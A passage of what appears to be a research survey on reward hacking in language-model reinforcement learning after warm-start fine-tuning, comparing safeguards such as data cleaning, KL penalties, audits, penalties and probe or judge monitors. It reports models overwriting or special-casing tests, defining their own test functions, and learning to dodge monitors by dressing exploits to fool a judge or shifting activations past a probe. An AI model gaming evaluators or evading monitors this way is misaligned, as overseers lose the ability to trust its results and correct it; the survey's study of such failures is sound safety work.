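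Lower entropy is the weakest of the explanations. For the 3-billion-parameter student on HealthBench, imitation produced less varied text than distillation at a similar score, which could leave reinforcement learning with fewer honest alternatives to reward. Sampling the teacher's answers at a higher temperature made the student's text more varied, though still less varied than after distillation. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the student's training reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for the standard answers and 0.776 for distillation. The researchers did not measure exploitation in this test. Exploitation may also partly cause low entropy. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), policies trained against an ordinary rubric reward collapsed into template-like answers late in training.

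### Agents that imitate an expert

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a gap between training reward and wider performance in customer-service agents. The agents handled airline and retail requests from a simulated user and updated a database. They earned a reward if the final database was correct and, where the task required it, an AI judge confirmed that they had given the user the necessary information.

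The researchers ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO from three starting points: a 4-billion-parameter model, a copy trained to imitate complete runs by a 31-billion-parameter expert, and a copy trained on the expert's written critiques of the smaller model's mistakes. Before reinforcement learning, imitation had raised success on held-out tasks from 47.8% to 53.3%. The imitation-trained model then reached a higher training reward than the original model, but its held-out success fell back to the original model's level. The critique-trained model finished with held-out success about 5 points above both.

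This could be overfitting rather than reward hacking. The expert's runs covered the same tasks later used in reinforcement learning, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that the student learned patterns specific to those tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. Such a student could complete the training tasks correctly and still fail on new ones. A developer who watched only the training reward could not tell whether the student was doing this or exploiting the evaluator. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is common.

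On WebShop, a simulated online store, imitating an expert's runs made three small models worse even without reinforcement learning. Their success rates fell from 24% to 43% before training to 15% to 19% after, and they tended to keep searching until they ran out of turns, without buying anything. The same models reached 59% to 65% after learning from critiques of their own mistakes. The expert that wrote the critiques could see the target product and its required features, but this did no visible harm.

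## When a warm start delays or limits exploitation

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit an evaluator without any prior fine-tuning, as happened with two of the eight models in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. A warm start could prevent this by teaching the policy to earn reward honestly before it finds an exploit. Several results support this idea, but few include a count of exploits.

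### Shortcuts that come before solutions

Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and exploits the evaluator equally often. Its first rewarded response is then as likely to be an exploit as a solution. If training on a teacher's samples raises the solution rate to 20% without changing the exploit rate, the chance that the first rewarded response is an exploit falls to about 0.5%.

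In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) observed reward hacking when they started reinforcement learning from the original model or from an early SFT checkpoint. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a navigation task, matrix calculations and a card puzzle in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In the one example that the paper plots, reward climbs during training while the success rate stays flat or low.

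That pattern fits the argument, but it is weak evidence. The caption does not name the task or the model, and the paper does not report an exploit rate or describe how the model earned its reward. If the reward included some credit for correct formatting, that alone could have made the curve rise.

Unrewarded behavior can deteriorate sharply without a warm start. In another of their runs, after 400 steps of GRPO from the original Qwen model, scores on three mathematics competitions had risen by one to five points, but the score on a safety test had fallen from 74.5 to 6.5. When SFT came first, the same model finished at 72.9 on the safety test. That run used DAPO instead of plain GRPO, so the warm start may not explain the whole difference.

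In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) report a clearer failure without SFT. They trained agents to finish tasks with limited-access tools and to use more powerful tools only as a last resort. The limited tools always failed on the first call and worked on the second, which made the powerful tools a tempting shortcut. The basic reward was 1 for finishing with limited tools and −1 for using a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

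When GRPO started from the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, reward collapsed to nearly zero. After SFT on example conversations, the same model learned to finish tasks with the limited tools. Because the evaluator penalized the shortcut, the experiment shows that a warm start can make the intended behavior learnable, but not that it protects against reward hacking when the evaluator rewards the shortcut.

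The argument is weaker for filtering a policy's own samples, because a pass/fail filter leaves the ratio of solutions to exploits unchanged. That ratio improves only if the model learns something from the samples that helps it solve problems more than it helps it cheat, such as how to finish a long calculation. A teacher can supply honest solutions directly, as in Khalifa and colleagues' clean-data control.

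### A narrower policy

SFT on a fixed set of responses also makes a policy's output less varied, which can make rare exploits even rarer. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions and compared the entropy of its next-token probabilities at several stages.

| Amount of SFT | Token entropy | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved in at least one of several attempts |
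|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 epochs | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

As training increased from 2 to 32 epochs (passes through the data), accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, but the model solved fewer problems when given several attempts. Reinforcement learning then improved the heavily trained model less. Its gradients were larger, but its parameters moved less and its reward rose less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of *plasticity*, meaning that later training can no longer change the model effectively.

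They did not measure exploits. A policy that reinforcement learning can hardly change should be slow to learn new exploits, but it will also be slow to learn anything else. A developer could probably get similar protection by starting from a less heavily trained model and running fewer steps.

Low variety also tends to delay the discovery of an exploit more than it prevents it. Suppose SFT cuts an exploit's rate from 0.1% to 0.001%. With 256 responses per step, the exploit goes from appearing about once every 4 steps to about once every 390. If the rate then stays constant, a run of 300 steps has a 46% chance of never producing the exploit, and a run of 3,000 steps has about a 0.05% chance.

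A warm start makes exploits rarer only if they are missing from the fine-tuning set. If some exploits passed the filter, the narrower policy has fewer alternatives to them. New correct solutions also become rarer, which matters most on hard prompts.

Making the policy more random does not easily bring those solutions back. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems that it almost never solved. In one run they rewarded higher entropy, and in another they loosened GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a response's probability. Entropy rose in both runs, sharply in the first, but the model solved about the same share of problems at least once in eight attempts as it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

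Extra randomness might even favour exploits. Producing a lone "{" takes only one unlikely token and an early stop, whereas a correct solution to a hard problem may need hundreds of suitable tokens in a row. This is a guess, because Qu and colleagues did not count exploits. They also did not compare models with and without an SFT stage in these runs, although they say that distilling expert solutions into the model often limits the gains from reinforcement learning.

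Putting the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt did help. The model then reached the answer often enough to earn reward, and it later solved more of the hard problems without the hint. The model did not imitate the human solutions, so this method produced more honest successes without narrowing the policy through SFT.

Jin and colleagues' results suggest that a warm start can be too long as well as too short. They tested each model on a version of the card puzzle with different values for the face cards. Starting from the Qwen model's SFT checkpoint 800, GRPO raised accuracy on the changed puzzle from 14.1% to 19.7%. Starting from checkpoint 1500, it raised accuracy on the original puzzle from 61.1% to 67.5% but lowered accuracy on the changed one from 14.1% to 7.7%. The second result looks like overspecialisation, since a model can solve the original puzzle honestly and still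 fail the changed one.

### How far reinforcement learning moves the policy

A policy that already does the task well may need less reinforcement learning, and so be less exposed to the evaluator's flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. The study used a large reward model in place of human judgement, and smaller reward models trained on its labels as the flawed evaluators.

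Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in true reward. The measurements fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both curves, true reward rises, then falls as the policy exploits more of the evaluator's errors. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

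Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which true reward peaks: α/(2β) for best-of-n and e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Filtering with the evaluator uses up part of the available gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, true reward under best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-30 has a divergence of 2.43 but already achieves 86% of the maximum gain, so further selection by the same evaluator can raise true reward only slightly more.

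A developer can't add the KL divergence from filtering to that from reinforcement learning and look up the total on a single curve. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods' results looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true reward.

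Their experiments also give a reason to doubt that a better start makes an evaluator harder to exploit. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. This comparison is only suggestive, because the policies differed in size rather than in whether they had a warm start, and all of them had already been through SFT on human demonstrations.

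Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the evaluator, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. In a simplified model, they proved that

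gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the spread of true reward, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the bound. Using a hundred times more comparisons raises this threshold by only about 4.6 nats.

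Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. They optimised with best-of-n and a direct reweighting of responses, so their results don't show that the formula holds for GRPO or PPO.

### Movement that the KL penalty misses

Both sets of formulas measure distance from a starting policy, and evaluator-filtered fine-tuning changes what counts as the start. Call the original policy π₀, the filtered one π₁ and the final one π. Then

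KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π₁) + the average of log(π₁(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over responses from π.

A penalty measured from the warm-started policy includes only the first term on the right. With a pass/fail filter and exact fitting, the omitted term is log(1/p) for every accepted response, where p is now the acceptance rate. At 20% acceptance, the penalty omits 1.61 nats. The policy can therefore move further for the same penalty, but the penalty does not favour exploits over honest solutions because the omitted amount is the same for both.

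Best-of-n gives the largest discount, up to log n per round, to the responses the evaluator scores highest. If those are exploits, repeated filtering can make the penalty almost irrelevant. The next table shows the penalty for a policy that moves entirely to the earlier family of exploits, keeping their relative frequencies the same. These exploits start at 0.01% of responses and always outscore everything else. The table uses a coefficient of 0.05, as Yang and colleagues did with a frozen copy of their SFT model as the reference.

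| Rounds of best-of-30 before reinforcement learning | Exploit rate in the reference policy | KL divergence after moving entirely to exploits | Penalty at a coefficient of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.30% | 5.8 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.003 |

If an exploit earns a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.46 cancels nearly half of it, while a penalty of 0.003 is negligible. These figures assume exact fitting and a penalty on the whole response, so a real policy would probably lose this protection more slowly. Measuring the penalty from the original model would include the change caused by filtering, but it would also penalise the useful skills and formats the model learned during SFT.

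Aouad and colleagues' theorem has the same restriction. It requires a starting policy that contains no information about the rewards. A policy trained on evaluator-approved samples does contain such information, so a developer who measures K from that policy can't rely on the bound.

The penalty may offer little protection. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, but it agrees with Damani and colleagues' later finding that penalties of up to 0.01 did not stop exploitation of the arithmetic puzzle.

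### Starting again from the SFT policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what happens when successive stages of reinforcement learning start from different policies. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, although here a reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of people. Each of four rounds had three steps:

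1. Sample pairs of responses from the latest policy and label the better one in each pair.
2. Train a new, much smaller reward model on the labels.
3. Run 6,000 steps of PPO against the new reward model.

For the third step, the researchers restarted from the original SFT policy, continued from the last policy, or started from a point between the last policy's parameters and the parameters it had started from. Restarting from SFT gave the least over-optimisation and the highest true reward. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite a new reward model each round. The researchers attribute this partly to falling entropy, which left little variety for further training to work with.

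Starting from an intermediate point produced steady average improvement but did not correct the runs that had over-optimised most. This method also measured its KL penalty from each round's starting point, so the penalty began each round at zero while the total distance from the SFT policy could keep growing. By the fourth round, policies that had not restarted from SFT were already far from the SFT policy before that round's training began.

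The experiment is only indirect evidence about evaluator-filtered fine-tuning. All the policies began with SFT on ordinary demonstrations, so there is no comparison with a policy that skipped it. The earlier stages were long PPO runs, which apply far more optimisation pressure than one round of filtering, and the evaluator changed between rounds. The results do show that damage from earlier optimisation can persist when a later stage starts from the same policy, even after the evaluator improves. The advantage of restarting came from using a policy that no reward model had shaped, whereas fine-tuning on evaluator-approved samples already shapes the policy to the evaluator.

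### A careful procedure that did not last

Reinforcement learning can remove the intended behavior even when SFT has taught it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model to handle simulated prescription refill requests. The model saw an incomplete case, could ask about findings such as kidney function, and then chose an action such as approving, changing or refusing the refill. Its reward was the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

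The SFT stage used 800 simulated conversations that demonstrated which questions to ask. The researchers then ran GRPO and tested the agent on 60 new cases, 7 of them high-risk.

| Stage | Questions per case | Average reward | Average reward on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2 | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| After SFT | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.032 |

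SFT made the agent more careful but also led it to ask too many questions in harmless cases. GRPO raised the average reward but lowered performance on high-risk cases below the original model's. The average still rose because asking 1.5 fewer questions added 0.045 to the reward per case, while the loss on the 7 high-risk cases lowered the average over all 60 by only about 0.019.

Murphy and Saenz classify the final policy as exploiting the reward. Whether that label fits depends on what the developer wants, because the average reward correctly added up the values they had assigned. If a developer gives rare emergencies more weight than they have in the average, the policy scored well while doing the job badly.

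A second version of GRPO gave the agent extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient. At an early checkpoint, the agent's reward on high-risk cases was 0.205, compared with −0.007 under ordinary GRPO at a comparable point. By the end of training, it had fallen to 0.043. In this single run with few high-risk cases, the extra credit delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

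Another experiment by the same researchers illustrates a risk of filtering out rare or difficult cases. They fine-tuned an agent for emergency diagnosis on data with no high-risk examples, and it never chose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of those examples, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled conversations. Two forms of GRPO then raised its average reward on high-risk cases, but neither made it reliably follow a near-optimal procedure. With the version that rewarded informative questions, the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-optimal attempt out of 12 fell from 100% to 14%.

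If an evaluator rejects nearly every attempt at a hard case, a model's own filtered samples can contain almost no examples of it. Reinforcement learning may then have too few honest attempts at that case to reinforce, even if the warm-started model performs well on average.

### What a direct test would need to measure

None of these studies ran reinforcement learning from all four starting points compared earlier (the base model and models fine-tuned on unfiltered, evaluator-filtered and true-filtered samples) while using the model's own samples and counting exploits. Jin and colleagues come closest to testing whether a policy without a warm start hacks sooner, but they did not vary the filter. Khalifa and colleagues varied the filter but used samples from a teacher instead of the model's own.

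A low exploit count at the end of such a test would be ambiguous, because a policy that has lost its plasticity may rarely exploit the evaluator but also learn very little. Researchers could distinguish this from resistance to exploitation by comparing exploit rates at equal levels of true reward as well as after equal numbers of steps. They would also need to record KL divergence from the original model in every arm, so that they don't underestimate how far a filtered policy has moved.

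The runs would have to continue well past when the base model starts to exploit the evaluator. If a warm start delayed exploitation from step 100 to step 250, a 200-step experiment would make it look as if the warm start had prevented exploitation. Each arm would also need several runs, because the onset of exploitation in SimHack varied considerably between runs of the same recipe.

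## What cleaner data and other safeguards change

A developer who suspects that a fine-tuning set contains exploits might apply the same evaluator more strictly, for example by requiring each response to pass several times. This may help in some cases but isn't guaranteed to, because the evaluator's verdicts don't show which accepted responses are wrong. More dependable safeguards usually use information from outside the evaluator.

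### Two possible truths and one training record

Moya and colleagues prove this limit for a fixed pass/fail evaluator. For example, the prompt for the earlier program, which returns "true" for every year divisible by four, might not say which years matter. The program is correct if the task covers only 1901 to 2099 and an exploit if it covers all years, but it passes the tests in both cases.

If two training runs, one for each version of the task, have the same starting model, prompts, tests and random choices, both models write the same first response, get the same test result and receive the same update. Every later step matches too, so the two runs leave identical records, down to the parameters and gradients. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

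Even if we know that some exploits exist, for every accepted response there is a possible set of true labels under which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. No rule based on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without also reducing correct responses. This is because two possible sets of true labels can swap which responses are correct and which are exploits, so an update that reduces exploits under one reduces correct responses under the other. A KL penalty has the same limit because it uses only the policy and the evaluator.

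The proof is about reinforcement learning, but its argument also applies to filtering, because both truths produce the same accepted samples and therefore the same fine-tuning set. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible truth, but a method can still succeed on a particular task. For example, a developer who knows that no honest solution edits the test file can rule out many possible truths and use that knowledge to catch exploits.

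### Auditing some of the accepted responses

An *audit* gives the true verdict on an accepted response. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each reinforcement learning update. Let p_A be the probability that the policy produces one of the audited exploits, and let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate. Moving the parameters along −∇p_A makes those exploits rarer, but it can make correct responses rarer too, because both depend on the same parameters. The correction therefore leaves out the part of ∇p_A that lies along g:

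correction = −λ × [∇p_A − (g·∇p_A / ‖g‖²) g]

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction is at right angles to g, so it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises at that moment. If the evaluator accepts every correct response, any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct responses. Exploits become rarer overall if the audited exploits are representative enough and the correction outweighs the reward's pressure toward exploits.

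In the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO reached 2.2% correctness on test prompts. The correction raised this to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. In a simpler simulation, the correction without the projection at first reduced correct responses as well as exploits.

These conditions favoured auditing, because half of the accepted examples in the warm start were exploits. Suppose instead that exploits make up 1% of accepted responses and the evaluator accepts 60% of the 256 responses in each step. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would then take about 38 audits per step, or about 11,500 over 300 steps, and would find an exploit only once every two or three steps. The correction would therefore be noisy early on, when the exploit is still rare.

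### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Khalifa and colleagues' clean-data control kept one model from exploiting Countdown-Code, but *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where removing every exploit from the data was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with visible tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to include a special case for the wrong test. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and 28% of its responses special-cased. The researchers then sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining exploits with an AI judge and by hand, which left 146 examples.

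Fine-tuning the model on these examples reduced exploitation when the encouraging prompt stayed in the training data. Fine-tuning on the same responses without the prompt significantly increased exploitation on new problems of the same kind, to nearly the level that followed from training only on exploits with the prompt left in.

The likely explanation lies in the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered adding a condition to get around a wrong expected value, then wrote an ordinary function that returned the smallest of three numbers. SFT makes the whole response more probable, including the thought of cheating, so with the encouraging prompt removed, the model learns to think of cheating unprompted.

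When other models were trained on the same examples without the prompt, exploitation rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often exploited the tests before training. In every model, however, exploitation was higher than after training with the prompt left in. The effect therefore can't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own text.

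Readers of the post raised several objections:

- **The data might not have been clean.** The AI judge missed two or three exploits, which the researchers caught by hand. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge.
- **Filtering might have changed the mix of problems.** Discarding exploits could remove the problems where cheating comes most naturally. Drawing ten responses per problem reduces this effect, since many of those problems still yield an honest response.
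- **Training and testing still differed.** The researchers removed exploits from the training responses, but the model could produce them freely in the test.
- **The comparison with training on exploits was uneven.** That training kept the encouraging prompt, so the model could learn to exploit the tests mainly when told to.

Several readers also asked what would happen if the model were trained on the answers without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this test would be informative, but the post doesn't include it, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their evaluators today.

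The result is consistent with Countdown-Code, where clean data worked. There, the teacher and student saw the same prompt, and nobody encouraged the teacher to cheat. Once the exploits were removed, the remaining reasoning was probably mostly about arithmetic. The teacher's and student's prompts also differ when the teacher writes with a rubric in view and the student learns to imitate the answers without it.

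*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that can reduce exploitation by sampling responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then training on them as if the prompt had permitted it. This kept models from learning to write special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions and flatter users. The developer doesn't need to label exploits, but does need some idea of what they might look like to write the prompts.

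### Documents that only describe exploitation

A model can become more likely to exploit an evaluator without training on demonstrations of exploits. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two collections of documents. One described a fictional Claude that often exploits its reward, and the other described a Claude that never does. Neither collection demonstrated an exploit. The researchers then trained several pretrained models on one collection or the other.

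| Model | Before | After documents about a Claude that exploits | After documents about a Claude that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The percentages are rates of reward hacking on model-written tasks, such as writing a phone review that exaggerates the phone's features. One smaller model did not exploit more after the first collection, and another did not exploit less after the second.

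More serious exploits stayed rare. After a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only formatting, the Haiku model trained on the first collection tried to overwrite the tests for Python problems in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. The version trained without such documents tried in 0.02% of cases and never succeeded. At 256 responses per step, a 0.03% success rate would produce about one successful exploit every 13 steps for reinforcement learning to reward.

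Training closer to what Anthropic uses in production reduced test overwriting to zero or within error of zero, although some subtler effects remained. A further experiment suggests that low rates after such training can be misleading. Hu and colleagues trained models that showed very little reward-seeking after SFT in a simple environment that encouraged exploitation. All of the models exploited it more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about a Claude that exploits its reward showed substantially more reward-seeking.

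A filter that checks only answers can't remove a tendency of this kind from the model being fine-tuned. The experiment used far more text on the subject than a model would normally see (92 million tokens in the smaller collection and 150 million in the larger), and Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. It therefore shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in ordinary training.

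### Penalties and prompts in Countdown-Code

Some safeguards act during reinforcement learning, after any contaminated fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues tested several on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on the set that contained exploits. They applied a *penalty* that reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They also tried adding warnings to the prompt against changing the tests. With *inoculation prompting*, they instead told the model about the loophole during training and removed that text afterwards.

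| Safeguard | Exploitation | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Below 20%, with larger penalties working better | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild warning | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Levelled off near 0.4 |
| Strict warning | Below 20%, sooner than with penalties | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Nearly 100% in training, almost none once the text was gone | Fell early, then partly recovered |
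| Exploits removed before SFT | Near zero throughout | About 0.78 |

Under the strict warning, the model had a low exploit rate but had also stopped solving puzzles, so the exploit rate alone would have made the warning look like a success. Penalties were the best option during reinforcement learning, and their benefit carried over to other tasks. As the penalty grew, exploitation fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

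Under GRPO, a partial penalty for exploits offers no protection on puzzles the policy cannot solve. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and earn 0, and the eighth is an exploit. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the exploit has an advantage of about 2.6 whether it earns 1 or 0.25. The penalty works when enough attempts in the group succeed honestly to raise the average reward above what the exploit earns.

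The penalty also requires a way to recognise exploits. In Countdown-Code, every exploit changes a file, so comparing the file with the original catches it. This comparison would not catch a wrong program that passes an incomplete test suite without changing any files.

### Detectors that make mistakes

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares penalties with *screening*, which leaves flagged responses out of the update. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on LeetCode problems without a warm start. The model could define its own `run_tests()`, the loophole later used in SimHack. After 200 steps without a safeguard, it exploited this loophole 79% of the time.

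With a perfect detector, penalties reduced exploitation to about zero, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. As exploitation rose slightly under screening, the model also wrote its own run_tests() more often, even when its program was correct, and screening did not remove those responses. Removing exploits from a fine-tuning set has the same limitation, because it stops training from reinforcing them but does not train against them or the habits that accompany them.

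Penalties also worked better than screening when the detector was imperfect. An AI judge classified only about half of responses correctly during training, though it caught 85% to 95% of exploits. It still gave some protection when used for penalties, but failed to prevent exploitation in two of three runs when used for screening. When a detector screens out most of a batch, any exploit it misses has a large influence on the update. However, screening did less harm to the model's programming, with scores about 2.3 percentage points higher than with penalties at the same detector accuracy.

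A penalty can also be too small for the detector's error rate. In this experiment, a correct program earned 3.5, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. An exploit that escaped detection 10% of the time therefore earned an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

That is more than an honest failure earns. Exploitation took hold in one of three runs with a simulated detector of this accuracy. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also punish wrongly flagged honest programs more.

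The same numbers show how a warm start could help. If the detector also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and the policy solves a share s of problems, an honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.2 + 3s. This exceeds the 0.8 for an exploit once s is above 20%. The original model solved roughly 12% of problems, so its honest attempts would average 0.56. Fine-tuning that raised the success rate to 35% would bring the average to 1.25. No experiment has tested this combination, and the calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random.

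### Learning to evade the detector

Real detectors make systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the programming experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per condition and 400 steps. They tested penalties based on an AI judge and on a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained with the judge penalty solved only slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer.

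Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the real detectors or better, even when the real ones were more accurate before training. The simulated detectors made errors at random, so there was no pattern to learn. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that a judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers was easier to exploit.

The policy learned to make its exploits look legitimate to the judge. The share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% when the judge set the penalty, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Against the probe, the policy first relied on exploits that the probe already missed. Once exploits were common, the policy's activations also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

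These results are much less encouraging than those from 2025, when penalties based on a probe prevented exploitation in all three runs. The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. The earlier probe was trained on exploits of the same kind of programming loophole, while the later one was trained on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on exploits from three unprotected runs, it prevented exploitation in repeats of those runs. It also suppressed exploitation in seven runs with the training data in a different order, but the policy's activations still shifted to evade it.

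A developer could therefore allow reward hacking in a few trial runs and train a detector on the resulting exploits. Measuring the exposure of known exploits beforehand could help the developer decide which ones are most important to detect. Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems reduced exploitation with or without a detector, which agrees with the earlier evidence that exploits spread mainly on hard problems.

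*Steering RL Training* also tested inoculation prompting, but it worked less well than in Countdown-Code. After the prompt was removed, some runs had low rates of exploitation, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt also harmed the model's programming ability the most.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a safeguard that needs no detector. It applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions over the words of the prompt and leaves the response free to change. On three tasks, exploitation stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was the same or better. These results are consistent with the limit that Moya and colleagues proved, because success on three tasks is not a guarantee. The penalty may protect less after a contaminated warm start, because if its reference is a policy already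 fine-tuned on exploits, it might preserve that policy's interpretation of the task.

### What information each safeguard needs

| Safeguard | Extra information | When the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing exploits before SFT | A true verdict on every sample | Once for a fixed dataset |
| Changing the prompt between sampling and training | A guess at the likely exploits | When writing the prompts |
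| Penalty or screening | A detector that the policy cannot easily fool | At every reinforcement learning step |
| Audit correction | True verdicts on some accepted responses | Throughout reinforcement learning |
| KL penalty on the prompt | A trustworthy reference policy | At every reinforcement learning step |
| Training on the true reward | A true verdict on every response | Throughout reinforcement learning |

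Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the fine-tuning data where a one-time check is feasible, and using a penalty otherwise. Their filtered set had 15,599 samples, while 300 steps of reinforcement learning with 256 responses per step would produce 76,800. The advantage of having fewer samples to check shrinks with expert iteration, because each round produces new ones.

The check must also catch errors that the evaluator misses. When language models regraded the hardest problems for Rao and colleagues, they missed at least half of these errors. A check that caught 90% of the exploits in Khalifa and colleagues' data would leave about 19, or 0.12% of the set. Nobody has tested whether so few exploits would still lead to exploitation during reinforcement learning.
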